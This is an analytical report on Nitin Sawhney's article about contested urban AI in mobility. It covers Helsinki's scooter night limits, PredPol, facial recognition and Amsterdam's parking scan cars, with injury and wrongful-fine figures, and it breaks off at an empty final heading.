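# Nitin Sawhney's "Contestations in urban mobility": rights, risks and responsibilities for urban AI

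## The article's theory and its framework

*Contestations in urban mobility* (2022), by Nitin Sawhney, is a research article about the algorithms that cities and companies use to manage how people move, and the disputes that follow. *AI & Society* published it online, free to read, on 4 July 2022. Sawhney was Professor of Practice in the Department of Computer Science at Aalto University in Finland from 2020 to 2025, according to *Nitin Sawhney*, his profile page at the University of the Arts Helsinki. His background is in computational media and human-centred design, which helps explain why the article closes with advice to designers. The article later became part of *Urban AI* (2023), a special issue of *AI & Society* whose 23 contributions range from cyclists' encounters with self-driving cars to city managers' views of AI.

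Sawhney defines urban AI broadly, to include algorithms, the data they use and the policies around them, wherever these run or shape life in a city. A rule that slows rental scooters near a row of bars counts, even if it involves no machine learning.

Nobody has a full count of such systems. The closest for transport in Europe is in *Mapping the adoption of artificial intelligence in urban mobility* (Cai, 2026). Cai searched an EU transport observatory and the official websites of 1,462 cities and found 107 AI deployments in 82 cities by the end of 2025. Eight of them date from 2022, the year of Sawhney's article, compared with 35 from 2024 and 36 from 2025. The total is a minimum, because Cai could count only what cities publicise and describe as AI. It omits Amsterdam's parking scan cars, the system Sawhney examines most closely, and the only Dutch entry is a set of cameras in The Hague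 that classify boats.

### From getting around to a right

Sawhney begins by broadening the meaning of mobility. Transport matters, he writes, because people need to reach clinics, schools, jobs and places of leisure, and someone who cannot move about cannot take full part in society. He then adds the freedom to assemble and protest in the city without surveillance or coercion. This addition matters most to his argument because it connects technologies that a transport planner's definition would treat as largely unrelated. A police camera at a demonstration and a bike-share scheme, for example, both affect whether a person can be in a street on their own terms. However, the definition's boundary is vague, since it is hard to think of an urban technology that would fall outside it.

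Sawhney draws on the right to the city to make mobility something people can claim. The French philosopher Henri Lefebvre proposed this right in 1968, in protest at the way capitalism turned urban life into a commodity. The geographer David Harvey developed the idea in 2008, treating the right as primarily a collective power to change the city and only secondarily an individual's access to what the city already offers. Social movements in Europe and Latin America have used the idea mainly for housing, squatters' rights and public space. Sawhney extends it to "free movement", by which he means mobility that is affordable, unconstrained and unmanipulated, and he likens it to the ethos of free software. The word "unmanipulated" extends the claim beyond older obstacles, such as fares that poor families cannot pay, to algorithms that decide where vehicles will be available and steer people without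 their knowing.

Such a right is of little use to people who cannot see how the system works. Sawhney therefore argues that access to information should itself count as a digital right to the city. This information includes what a service costs, where it operates, who actually gets it, and the data and algorithmic rules behind it. He admits that publishing data does not secure the right, because using city data portals takes technical skill. Non-specialists at a workshop he helped run in New York struggled with bike-share records.

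Sawhney draws on the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whose theory of agonistic pluralism starts from the claim that some democratic conflicts have no rational solution that everybody could accept. If she is right, an announced consensus often means that somebody lost and has no recognised way to say so. Mouffe wants conflict to have limits, so she distinguishes enemies, who try to destroy each other, from adversaries. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, disagree about what it requires, and accept each other's right to fight for their own interpretation. She calls this "conflictual consensus".

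Sawhney applies the idea to how technology is introduced in cities. He writes that either a government or a market imposes it, or somebody organises a participatory process that seeks agreement and so ignores or silences dissenters, especially those from marginalised groups. His remedy is contestation, which requires both objecting and deliberating about alternatives.

The parts of this theory fit together less well than Sawhney suggests. Harvey's right to the city requires a "we" that remakes the city together, while Mouffe holds that people form every "we" against some "they". Sawhney does not address this tension. He barely mentions Mouffe after the introduction, and in later sections he writes of cooperation, trust and "reconciling responsibilities", which is close to the vocabulary she distrusts.

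### Rights, risks and responsibilities

Under the framework, anyone examining an urban AI system works out which rights it affects, what risks it creates and who is responsible for what.

Sawhney discusses three rights at length but does not treat the list as complete. Nearly 120 countries have laws supporting the right to information, though people often need lawyers or journalists to use them. The right to privacy is a power to reveal oneself selectively, and it covers a person's location, movements, messages and transactions. The right to equality and non-discrimination dates back to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Here Sawhney is most concerned with discrimination that designers build into a system without stating it. Towards the end of the article, he adds rights to culture and to a livelihood.

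Sawhney does not define risk himself. He borrows from the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, then still a proposal, which defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. His examples, which follow the same pattern, are location records that let someone re-identify a traveller, camera errors that get the wrong driver accused, and a company that denies its service to a district. He uses "risk" to mean a way in which a system could violate a right or hurt somebody, and he does not assign likelihoods or magnitudes.

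Sawhney assigns responsibility to nearly everyone. Companies and cities are caretakers of the mobility data they hold. A city that buys its software from a contractor is still responsible for privacy and non-discrimination. Providers must assess and document high-risk systems, and advocacy groups should take part in that work. Where the law offers no enforceable remedy, Sawhney expects residents to confront the authorities through legislative and civic action. This is an odd duty to place on people a system may have harmed, although it follows from the value he puts on dispute.

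Sawhney takes a very broad view of whose rights count, one that includes non-citizens. A right to the city limited to citizens would exclude migrants, who pass the same cameras as everyone else even if they cannot vote. He also lists migrants among those who already face greater risks in cities.

Sawhney's framework also includes rivers and animals. His main example is the Whanganui river in New Zealand, which Māori hold sacred. In March 2017 the country's parliament recognised the river, under the name Te Awa Tupua, as an indivisible living whole with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Māori tribes and other New Zealanders depend on the river, so protecting it also protects their livelihoods. Sawhney imagines an urban AI system based on this idea. Sensors would monitor a city river's ecological health, and software would warn boat operators, cut traffic or raise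 tolls when the river was under strain. Engineers, city agencies, Indigenous communities and environmental groups would oversee the system.

The comparison also shows a gap in the framework. Sawhney says who should oversee his imagined system, but not who would speak for the river when the overseers disagree. A river cannot dispute anything itself, so New Zealand's statute created an office, Te Pou Tupua, in which one person nominated by the Crown and one nominated by the tribes act on the river's behalf.

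### What Indigenous protocols add

Sawhney does not think regulation is enough, so he also draws on a 2020 position paper by Jason Edward Lewis and other Indigenous researchers. They define a protocol as a community's guidelines for starting, keeping and changing relationships, and they apply this idea to AI. In their view, a new AI system creates relationships among the people who make it, the people who live with it and the materials that go into it, and each relationship brings duties in both directions.

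One contributor, Suzanne Kite, applies the idea to a physical computing device, using the Lakota way of building a sweat lodge as her model. The device's builders first ask why anyone wants it. They consult "knowledge keepers" who understand computation, materials and ethics, and they identify everyone and everything the device will affect, including the minerals in it and the place where it will stand. They obtain the materials sustainably, arrange the code carefully and announce the finished device to those it affects. They also plan for its repair, reuse and end of life. Kite writes that Lakota people look seven generations ahead when making decisions, and that protocols change as decisions take effect.

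Two things in this are new to the framework. One is time. The proposed AI Act covered systems from the moment a provider put them on the market or into service, whereas a protocol starts earlier, with whether the thing should exist, and continues until someone dismantles it. The other is reciprocity: a city that collects data about a neighbourhood would owe the neighbourhood something back. Sawhney's closing list for designers of urban AI draws heavily on both. In shortened form, he asks them to

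1. consider the purpose of a system, and what introducing it will do to society and the environment;
2. move human agency out of the centre, while deciding collectively with Indigenous people, non-Indigenous people and non-human stakeholders;
3. design for the whole life of the system, including its termination or reuse;
4. adopt policies and practices that mediate the rights and risks of everyone involved, so as to secure trust, accountability and good governance.

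The original three headings remain only in the fourth item. Lewis and his colleagues insist that nations and even single communities have their own protocols, rooted in their own ways of knowing, and they include locality among their principles. General guidelines for any European city, drawn from a Lakota ceremony, also fit poorly with that view. Sawhney presents the protocols as lessons and does not say whose protocol a city without an Indigenous community should follow.

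### A worked example: slowing scooters in Helsinki

Sawhney devotes one paragraph to a plan by the Swedish scooter company Voi. In 2021, after hospitals had reported a rise in night-time accidents, Voi announced that its rental scooters would slow automatically from 25 to 15 kilometres an hour in parts of Helsinki with many bars and restaurants, between 11 pm and 6 am at weekends. Sawhney credits the company with taking the initiative, notes that it was also protecting its market, and warns that firms could one day use AI to adjust speeds and availability without telling residents or the city. He does not apply his three headings to the case himself, as this report does below.

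The plan slightly restricts riders' right to move freely, because a slower scooter takes longer to get them home. Riders and other residents also have a right to know where the slow zones are, when they apply and what evidence supports them. The plan affects privacy because a company must know where a scooter is to slow it in a zone, and a record of late trips from particular bars reveals a good deal about a person. It also raises a question of equality, since the rule treats a sober waiter going home from a shift like a drunk customer and doesn't apply to people who own private scooters. Bodily safety is the reason for the plan, but it is not among the three rights Sawhney discusses at length, so it has to be counted as a risk.

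That risk falls mostly on riders. Vasara, Toppari and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and costs of electric scooter injuries in Helsinki*, counted 446 people with scooter injuries in the city's three adult emergency departments during 2021, of whom 434 were riders and 12 were pedestrians or cyclists. Of those hurt between midnight and 5 am, 75% were drunk. Home municipalities, employers and the national insurance institution largely shared the cost of hospital care and sick leave, which was about 1.7 million euros. The opposing risks are that a misplaced zone slows the wrong street and that location records are misused.

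Several parties could be held responsible in this case, and assigning a duty to each might still not establish who had to act first. Voi controlled the scooters' motors, and the city managed the streets. The police could stop dangerous riders, but Finnish law at the time set no alcohol limit for scooters. Riders had agreed to terms of service that forbade drunk riding.

The conflicts became public that summer. Bateman (2021) reported in *Finland considers partial e-scooter ban and lowers speed limits* that Arja Kobylin, an emergency doctor, wanted e-scooters banned on weekend nights. The transport minister, Timo Harakka, thought a categorical ban could be too stringent. Voi was willing to try night shutdowns but told Zag Daily, in *Operators introduce e-scooter night speed limit in Helsinki*, that scooters gave night workers and people out late a safe and affordable way home. Safety and mobility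 conflict here, as do precision and privacy. In 2023 Voi began a three-month Helsinki trial of a system that uses machine vision to recognise whether a scooter is on a pavement or a bike path and can slow it accordingly, as Hill (2023) described in *Voi and Drover AI collaborate Helsinki scooter project*. Such a system could spare riders a crude zone, but it would require more sensing in the street.

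### What the framework leaves undecided

All of these claims fit under Sawhney's headings, but the headings don't rank them. Kobylin and Voi could each fill in the framework honestly and keep the view they started with.

The article also contains no measurements, and in this case measurements change the argument. Tampere, another Finnish city, limited rental scooters to 15 kilometres an hour between midnight and 6 am in the summer of 2022. In *Association of Nighttime Speed Limits and Electric Scooter–Related Injuries*, Liukkonen, Aarnikko and colleagues (2023) found practically no change in the injury rate, which was 17.3 per 100,000 rides that summer and 17.8 the summer before. Helsinki's restrictions went further. In September 2021, the companies cut the limit across the city to 20 kilometres an hour by day and 15 at night, and withdrew their scooters from midnight to 5 am on weekend nights.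 In *Speed and Nighttime Usage Restrictions*, Pakarinen, Kobylin and colleagues (2023) compared January to August of 2021 with the same months of 2022 and found that injuries fell from 19 to 9 per 100,000 rides.

Neither study isolates Voi's plan, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that riders had learned to ride or had read the news. But the slow zones had been in force since 7 July 2021, inside the period that Pakarinen and colleagues treat as unrestricted, so the large drop came after stronger measures replaced them. Between 5 am and midnight, when the only change was the lower top speed, the rate still fell from 13 to 8. These figures suggest that slowing scooters at night, the measure Sawhney describes, did little by itself, and that the lower daytime speed and probably the weekend ban did more. This matters for weighing rights, because the mild restriction may have limited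 riders' freedom while hardly improving safety, whereas the severe one reduced injuries. Sawhney's headings would lead a careful user to ask about this, but answering the question required hospital records and trip counts.

Helsinki has had three arrangements for who restricts rental e-scooters since 2021. In July 2021 the companies slowed their own scooters. In September the city and the companies reached an agreement. In its announcement, *Speed and weekend use of rentable e-scooters restricted* (2021), the city described the restrictions as voluntary and said that "authoritarian restrictions" were not its first choice. Since 2026 companies have needed a city licence, whose terms set speeds, areas, hours and fleet sizes, according to City of Helsinki's *Electric scooters*. Weekend-night service now stops at 11 pm. A company acting alone would fail Sawhney's test, because he asks for consultation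 with public bodies and residents. His framework gives no reason to choose between a voluntary agreement and a binding licence, provided that somebody consulted the people affected.

There is a good answer to the complaint that the framework does not rank safety against mobility. If Mouffe is right that conflicts of this kind have no neutral solution, ranking safety above mobility in advance would take the decision away from the people who have to live with it. The omission would then be deliberate, and the framework's purpose would be to show who has a stake. It does this well for the 2021 talks. The city called them "amicable discussions between the companies and the authorities". Kobylin, whose department was treating the injured, told Bateman she was dissatisfied with "the meeting they had yesterday". Her "they" suggests that she was not included, which anyone working through Sawhney's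 list of stakeholders would have noticed.

*Evaluation of electric scooter deployment in the City of Helsinki* (Mladenović, Dibaj and Lopatnikov, 2022), a study from Sawhney's own university, supports this answer. It recommended that the parties develop scooter policy together through "agonistic deliberation". The city, the transport ministry and three scooter companies, including Voi, funded the study, so the recommendation did not come from outside critics. The study's survey also shows why deliberation would not simply end the dispute. Both users and non-users wanted better streets, but non-users more often asked for better rules, while users more often asked for better parking.

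Yet Mladenović and colleagues attach conditions that Sawhney's framework lacks. They want the parties to compare measures by how far each changes behaviour and how feasible it is, and to set up procedures for collecting and sharing data. The appeal to dispute therefore justifies the lack of a ranking but not the lack of measurements. It also does not settle who decides. Adversaries can keep disagreeing about weekend nights, but someone needs the authority to decide whether the scooters run on a given Friday, and a duty to hear the losing side again.

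## Disputes by residents and civic groups: the workshop and the reported cases

Sawhney's article takes most of its disputes from newspapers, campaign reports and other researchers' papers. The exception is a series of design workshops he helped run in 2018 and 2019 at The New School, a university in New York. He taught media studies there and was studying how designers handle conflict in urban projects, according to The New School's *Nitin Sawhney GIDEST Faculty Fellowship Talk on Contestational Design, Friday April 12th*. For the workshops, the article refers readers to a 2020 conference paper by Sawhney and Anh-Ton Tran, *Ecologies of contestation in participatory design*. Participatory design means involving the people who will live with a technology in designing it.

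### The workshops at The New School

For the workshop, Sawhney partnered with Stae, a New York start-up that collected and standardised cities' open data. Its staff had already worked with municipalities and data activists, and had drawn attention to blocked bike lanes. The organisers invited over a dozen urban practitioners, data scientists and policy advocates to look at case studies and mobility data from neighbourhoods in Manhattan.

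The participants began with a role play, arguing as job creators, safety advocates, placemakers (people who want streets to be good places to spend time) or technology disrupters. They then worked in teams with Stae's software, starting with a "data scavenger hunt" through public trip records from Citi Bike, New York's bike-share scheme. They discussed how the data was captured, whom it served and what it meant for privacy. They also looked at how companies use such data to place docking stations. Some residents oppose a station on their street, while others feel left behind because their area is less lucrative.

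Participants with no background in data science had trouble finding and browsing the trip records, and many could not handle the volume of data on their laptops. Some found the interface unintuitive. People did not know what certain variables meant, which ones to search for, or how to write a query. According to Sawhney, they lacked knowledge of what particular variables and values stood for more than they lacked data science skills. Whoever publishes the data would have to explain these, since a statistics course would not.

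The clearest conflict concerned Chinatown, a traditional neighbourhood under pressure from gentrification, where loading trucks block the cycle lanes. Bike-share records cover rides but not deliveries, so anyone relying on them alone would see the trucks only as an obstruction. Participants saw the competing claims on the street only after comparing several layers of data.

The workshop gives decent support to Sawhney's admission that open data is not enough. The participants were mostly professionals, and if some of them struggled, residents with less time and training would probably do worse. But everyone used the same software, so the trouble may have come from Stae's interface as much as from the data. Sawhney gives no count of who failed at which task. Stae also had a stake in the finding, since its business was making city data usable.

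Sawhney hopes that such workshops can inform policy and help citizens' groups challenge city governments and companies. But he did not measure any outcomes, such as whether participants understood the data better afterwards, and he reports no policy changes.

The outcome of public participation can be measured. Fink's *Public Engagement and Bike Share Planning* (2019) summarised a study that compared the docking stations New York and Chicago built with the sites residents had asked for. In New York's 2014–2015 expansion, only 5% of new stations stood near any of the 2,000 sites the public had suggested. The figure for Chicago was 10%. The researchers did not conclude that asking the public was useless, and a low match has innocent explanations, such as a pavement too narrow for a station. Still, the comparison shows how often decision-makers do what participants asked, which a lively discussion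 cannot show.

### Who gets to take part

Even if a workshop changed policy, the change might benefit the wrong people. Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019) argue in *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design* that the design workshop, as researchers usually run it, is an activity for the privileged. It rewards a kind of creativity that educated, white, middle-class people have learned to perform, and it ends before anybody has fixed the problem.

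Their evidence comes from their own workshops with Black and Latino residents in Chicago. In one series, 13 Black adults aged 65 to 79, all with incomes below $20,000 a year, met five times to discuss health. Members of the research team had volunteered at the residents' centre for months beforehand, and they planned the sessions with one of its staff. Residents were still wary, and some remembered Northwestern University, where two of the researchers worked, using Black people in studies while denying them medical care. When the team handed out markers and coloured pencils for brainstorming, several people felt belittled. "It might make sense to you but it don't make sense to us," one said. Asking residents to imagine solutions without constraints also failed, because lack of money and access was the problem they had come to discuss.

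The series had some success. Residents reported a sense of ownership over their health and their neighbourhood, and the team changed its methods each week in response to their comments. Among other things, the residents mocked up a petition to the housing authority. This suggests that people with a grievance may prefer a tool that needs no dataset or software, which is awkward for a workshop like Sawhney's that starts from both.

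Harrington and colleagues do not discuss the New School workshops, but their criticism applies to the workshops in a different way. Inviting professionals avoids putting poor residents through a demeaning exercise, but it leaves other people to speak for them. Sawhney does not mention any Chinatown shopkeeper or delivery driver among the participants. A planner playing the part of an absent person can state that person's interest but cannot know which compromise they would refuse.

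Sawhney acknowledges much of this in the article, writing that the interface suited people with expertise in urban data, that large datasets expose an imbalance of power between citizens and institutions, and that drawing citizens' groups into research is far harder than offering them visualisations. *Civic Science … and the Politics of Participation*, a set of his teaching slides, also lists class, gender and race among the influences that researchers must recognise in any participatory project. The slides include an alternative to handing people a company's records. In 2011, a project used cheap balloons to photograph pollution around Brooklyn's Gowanus Canal, following an approach in which the community owns the data and the tools.

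Owning the data also has drawbacks. *Numbers will not save us* (2021) uses Mouffe's theory to describe a double bind in data activism. Data gives community organisers a way to act politically, but it can also make them responsible for documenting harms the state already knows about, and the figures may draw attention away from what they themselves have to say. On this view, a Chinatown resident who learned to query trip records would have gained a skill and possibly taken on unpaid work that the city should be doing.

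### Disputes outside the workshop

The cases Sawhney reports involve people with very different powers, and only some of them are residents. The disputes that led to a clear result were usually backed by more than a good argument.

In 2018 Coord, a New York firm, analysed where five companies had made scooters and dockless bikes available in Washington DC. It found scooters downtown and in affluent areas such as Georgetown and Dupont Circle, but none in the poorer neighbourhoods east of the Anacostia River. Sawhney treats this as a risk of algorithmic allocation. It may be one, but the scooters' locations alone don't show whether an algorithm or a manager chose them. The analysis brought the gap to public attention, and Sawhney reports no further result. He expects such gaps to last until citizens and officials demand fair access. The city has since used its permits to require operators to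 place vehicles in every ward, a power that neither Coord nor the residents had.

Norway's first contact-tracing app recorded users' locations so that health authorities could find people who had been near an infected person. In June 2020 the national data protection authority objected that the intrusion on privacy was out of proportion to the benefit. The government's health institute halted the app and deleted the data of more than 600,000 active users. An official body with legal powers brought this dispute, and no other dispute in the article achieved so much so quickly.

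Norway released a replacement in December 2020, built on a system from Apple and Google in which phones exchange anonymous codes over Bluetooth without recording their location. This answered the regulator's complaint, but Sawhney mentions a new concern that global technology companies were now setting the terms on which a state could respond to an epidemic. Anyone who looked only at privacy would consider the episode settled.

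In 2011, Los Angeles police began using PredPol, a program they had helped develop. It analysed past crimes to predict where new ones were likely, and the police sent patrols there. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, argued that this would reproduce racial bias. If officers have watched some districts more closely, those districts have more recorded crime, so the police send more patrols there, and the patrols record still more crime. PredPol's makers replied that it used crimes reported by victims and left out arrests. This weakens the coalition's argument but doesn't defeat it, because districts also differ in how readily people call the police. Researchers at New York University's AI Now Institute supported the coalition's concern with a study of cities whose police had a record of unlawful practices. They warned that data from such forces could carry those practices into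 the predictions.

Sawhney does not mention that the police department dropped PredPol in April 2020, two years before his article appeared. The coalition had campaigned against the program for years, but the police chief attributed the decision to the pandemic's effect on his budget. Both may have mattered, since opposition makes a program easier to cut. The company behind PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

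Sawhney combines two kinds of dispute over facial recognition. Researchers tested the software and published its errors, and after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, protesters challenged the police who used it.

Sawhney overstates some of the test results. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women, but it tested programs that guess a person's gender, not programs that identify people. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police photographs. Sawhney writes that the overwhelming majority of these members were Black and Latino. The organisation reported that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches, which is still a serious disparity, at about twice their share of Congress.

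Sawhney's main objection does not depend on these numbers, because he thinks that building systems of surveillance and control into a city perpetuates discrimination however well they work. Others hold that better training data would cure the bias. The difference matters to anyone disputing such a system. More accurate software weakens an objection based on errors but strengthens one based on power, because a camera that recognises every protester correctly is more useful to a government that wants to arrest them.

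In response to the disputes, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its software the same month, later extending the suspension indefinitely. Sawhney also cites Microsoft's sale of its stake in AnyVision, an Israeli firm, but Microsoft announced that sale in March 2020, before the protests, after a controversy over surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Companies can reverse such decisions, and other suppliers remained. European law has since gone further. The AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

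Protesters also filmed the police. Sawhney doubts that this is enough, because video of police violence has rarely led to convictions. The best-known exception came before his article was published, when a jury that had seen a bystander's video convicted Derek Chauvin in April 2021 of murdering Floyd. One conviction does not overturn the pattern, and this one required a prosecutor and a court as well as the video.

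### Can conflict and cooperation be reconciled?

Sawhney begins by defending conflict rather than the search for consensus, but most of his remedies are cooperative. City departments, private providers and advocacy groups would assess a system together, build "shared responsibility" and produce a service that people trust. He argues in his introduction that participatory processes silence dissenters, and it is unclear why this one would not.

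Part of the answer may be that he never thought conflict valuable in itself. In its notice for his April 2019 talk, The New School said he would show how conflict can "nurture or inhibit" productive design alternatives. If he believes conflict can do either, he has reason to look for settings where it does more good than harm, and a joint assessment could be one.

Mouffe's "conflictual consensus" is a fuller answer, because adversaries who share only basic principles can still cooperate a good deal. In Helsinki, Voi and the emergency doctors could agree on how to count and publish injuries while still disagreeing about whether scooters should run at night.

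Work on participatory design has examples of this. *Weaving Peace in a World of Conflict* (Maffei, Rugeles Joya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of papers on design amid polarisation and conflict. In one of these, Maramotti and Chiaravalloti describe young adults in an Italian prison who turned a list of tips for new inmates into a place for dialogue and dispute. The inmates could work together without having to agree about the prison, but having room to disagree did not give them control of it.

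In *Agonistic Arrangements*, Sivakumar observes that participatory and consensus-based environmental governance is limited in how it negotiates power between social groups. Sawhney's joint assessment has the same weakness. Even with an equal place in the discussion, a volunteer group may run out of time or money before it ends, while a city that already owns the cameras can wait.

Sawhney also expects the AI Act's assessments to strengthen trust and acceptance, and so enable wide use of urban AI. Mouffe's theory gives no reason to expect acceptance. The Los Angeles coalition could share a commitment to equality with the police department, accept the city's authority to decide, and still want PredPol ended. Asking the coalition to share responsibility for documenting and improving the program would have meant asking it to give up that position before the argument began. Conflictual consensus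 therefore supports Sawhney's call for common procedures, but not his hope that they will produce trust. A joint assessment consistent with his introduction would have to allow the conclusion that the city should not use the system at all, and let groups that reach this conclusion keep campaigning from outside.

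## Amsterdam's parking scan cars: the documents and the later record

Sawhney examined Amsterdam's automated parking control using documentation the city had published. The city charges for parking and limits permits to keep its streets liveable, and it uses scan cars to find out who has not paid.

### From camera to fine

Drivers in Amsterdam pay for parking at a meter or in an app, or hold a permit. The National Parking Register, a database run by the Dutch vehicle authority, records each right to park under the car's number plate. A scan car drives past and photographs the parked vehicle. Its software finds the plate in the image, reads the characters, and blurs bystanders and other plates. A second algorithm checks the plate against the register for that place and time. If the driver has a right to park, the city deletes the photographs and removes the plate number from its data after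 48 hours.

If the register shows no such right, an employee of P1, the company that enforces parking for the city, checks that the software has read the plate correctly and looks for signs that the driver was loading, unloading or waiting at a traffic light. In case of doubt, an inspector goes to look. Otherwise P1 passes the case to the municipal tax office, which looks up the owner and sends the fine. *Tax enforcement*, the city's current entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes this process. The city last changed the entry in July 2026. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) adds that a driver had five minutes after the scan to pay, and that the employee worked from four photographs.

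Legally, the fine is a demand for unpaid parking tax plus the cost of collecting it. The owner has six weeks to object through a website that shows the photographs. The city itself decides the objection, though people often call this step an appeal. Only an owner who loses the objection can go to an administrative court.

### What Sawhney took from the register

Sawhney read an earlier version of the entry, in a register that Amsterdam had built with help from the company Saidot. At the time the cars covered over 150,000 spaces, and they now cover more than 190,000. The city kept data for 48 hours if the driver had paid and for 13 weeks if not. It stated that the service worked the same way for every plate, whatever the car's model or the owner's profile, and rated the system "low-risk".

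Sawhney names three risks. The cameras may capture people, cars and homes as well as plates, and the police might ask for the stored locations. A misread plate may lead to a fine for someone who has a permit. If the scan cars visit some districts more often, people there will face more fines, a risk he compares with predictive policing in the United States.

Sawhney also examines the entry's account of privacy. The city described the data as images of plates with a location and a time, but it also offered objectors a "situation photo". He concluded from this that the city was storing pictures of the surroundings. The city acknowledges those pictures in the current entry, which no longer includes the 13-week limit. It now keeps data on unpaid parking for as long as objections and appeals require.

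Sawhney is less careful when he writes that the cars conduct "background checks on the drivers". The register check shows whether a plate has the right to park, and the tax office looks up the owner only after P1 has found no valid excuse. The larger problem is that an entry of this kind describes how the system should work, and Sawhney had no figures on how often it failed.

### The data protection authority's figures

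In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published national estimates in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving*. Its staff wrote to ten municipalities, nine of which used scan cars and answered the questions. They also interviewed suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. The authority does not name the municipalities, because it was not investigating whether they obeyed the law.

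The authority's staff scaled the answers up by population to the 40 largest municipalities, assuming that these are roughly the ones with scan cars. They estimate that the cars make 250–375 million scans a year, leading to 3–5 million fines. Municipalities cancelled about 10% of the fines after objections. Since some people never object to a wrongful fine, the authority puts the share of wrongful fines above 10%.

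The authority recommends judging the process by its false discovery rate, the share of issued fines that were wrongly issued:

false discovery rate = wrongful fines ÷ all fines

Suppose the cars make 300 million scans. At one fine per 75 scans, that gives 4 million fines, and if 10% are wrong, 400,000 of them are wrongful. Fewer people than that are affected, because some receive several. The false discovery rate, which is the share of fines that are wrong, is 10%, even though only 0.13% of all scans led to a wrongful fine. The two rates differ so much because most drivers have paid, so even a rare mistake produces many wrongful fines compared with the number of real offenders.

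These are rough estimates based on what nine municipalities reported about themselves. The authority also overreaches when it concludes that scan cars have sharply raised the share of fines that are wrongful, since it says earlier that its data are too incomplete for a comparison with enforcement without the cars. The claim that the number of wrongful fines has grown is easier to accept, because the cars check so many more vehicles. The German transport think tank Agora Verkehrswende says in *Digital unterstützte Parkraumkontrolle* that a scan car checks about ten times as many vehicles as a foot patrol.

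### What counts as a wrongful fine

The national estimates give no error rate for Amsterdam, but Agora Verkehrswende's chart *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026) presents the city's own figures. In 2025 the cars made about 62 million checks, and 1.2% of these led to a fine. Owners contested 17.7% of the fines, and the city upheld 63.9% of the objections. It cancelled about 11% of all fines, close to the national figure. The chart nevertheless gives the cars' reliability as 99.9%, because it measures cancelled fines against all checks.

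The chart also breaks down the successful objections by cause:

| Cause | Share of upheld objections |
|---|---|
| Driver's mistake, which the city forgave | 81.1% |
| Error in scanning or interpreting the data | 8.4% |
| Error in the parking-rights database or in data transmission | 7.6% |
| Other | 2.9% |

Amsterdam's register entry still lists a misread plate as the main risk, and Sawhney followed it in his paper. But by the city's count, scanning and interpretation errors together account for only about 7,000 of some 83,000 cancelled fines.

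Whether a fine is wrongful when the city forgives the driver's mistake is debatable. Someone who pays for an hour but types one wrong letter into the app has broken the rules, but the city has been paid. If such cases count, at least 11% of Amsterdam's fines were wrongful; otherwise the figure is about 2%, plus any wrongful fines that nobody contested. The authority's 10% is ambiguous in the same way because it is based on cancelled fines, and some municipalities included cancellations made for other reasons. The chart also uses the city's own classification, and a city has some interest in attributing errors to drivers. Agora Verkehrswende, which published the chart, favours scan cars and presents Amsterdam as a model for German towns.

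The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes the errors to missing context instead. The software usually reads plates accurately, but the car takes only still pictures as it passes. An officer on foot can walk round the vehicle and notice somebody unloading it or waiting for a passenger. This explanation is plausible, but the authority does not count how many fines each kind of missing context causes. It is consistent with Amsterdam's figures, because neither a camera nor the parking register can show that a driver paid for the wrong plate.

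Human review was supposed to catch such cases. In four of the nine municipalities, reviewers worked entirely at a desk. Three sent someone to the street when in doubt, as Amsterdam does, and two always sent someone. The authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute. At that speed they may just trust the machine, a tendency known as automation bias.

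Sawhney was therefore right that people entitled to park would receive fines. But the evidence suggests that the system more often identifies the car correctly and misses the facts that would excuse its driver.

Treating all number plates alike could disadvantage disabled drivers, because a Dutch disabled parking card belongs to a person rather than a plate. The card is a piece of paper behind the windscreen, which a reviewer looking at photographs can miss, and the rules for cardholders differ between municipalities. Sawhney reported the city's assurance that the service treats all plates alike but did not consider this disadvantage. An app introduced in 2024 lets cardholders link their card to up to three plates, but they need a digital identity and the skill to use it.

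### Disputing a fine

Amsterdam's main safeguard against wrongful fines is the owner's right to object, and most objections succeed. But fewer than one in five fined owners object, and the rest may include people who were wrongly fined and paid anyway. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that a municipality can estimate their number only by sampling uncontested fines.

In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities still required owners to pay while they waited for a decision on their objection, although a few have changed this since. Where the authority had figures, owners had 14 to 30 days to pay, compared with eight weeks for a traffic fine.

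Fast scanning makes a single mistake worse because the car may be scanned again during the days it takes for a letter to arrive. A ticket under the windscreen wiper warns the driver the same day. One resident who had reported a new number plate received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp because the municipality had not saved the change properly. In one of the four largest cities, owners with more than five unpaid fines risk a clamp, which costs 158 euros to remove, and then a tow for 461 euros. The authority calculated that five fines in one day could in theory grow to a debt of 1,000 euros within three weeks.

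Five of the nine municipalities had an automatic limit or alarm to prevent fines from accumulating. These ranged from a limit of one fine a day to an alert after the third fine. One city's limits included a maximum of five fines a day, which the authority considered almost no protection.

People also need to know what they are disputing. In January 2025, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car on the fine itself, and only one told owners that they could see the photographs. This matters for the right to information on which Sawhney relies, because everyone who is fined receives a notice, while few people will consult an algorithm register before parking.

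The register is also incomplete. At least 40 municipalities use scan cars, but the authority found entries for only about 15. Five of the nine municipalities in its survey still had none in December 2025, a year after it had written to them about the cars. The authority announced a check of all municipalities for 1 July 2026 but does not appear to have published the result. Some municipalities acted around that time. Breda, for which the authority had found no entry, had one by 30 June (Algorithm Register's *Scanauto*).

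Even a complete register would not classify scan cars uniformly. Amsterdam lists its cars as an "impactful" algorithm, the category the authority considers correct, while Rotterdam listed its own under "other algorithms" in the Algorithm Register entry *Parking control*.

### Privacy and new uses

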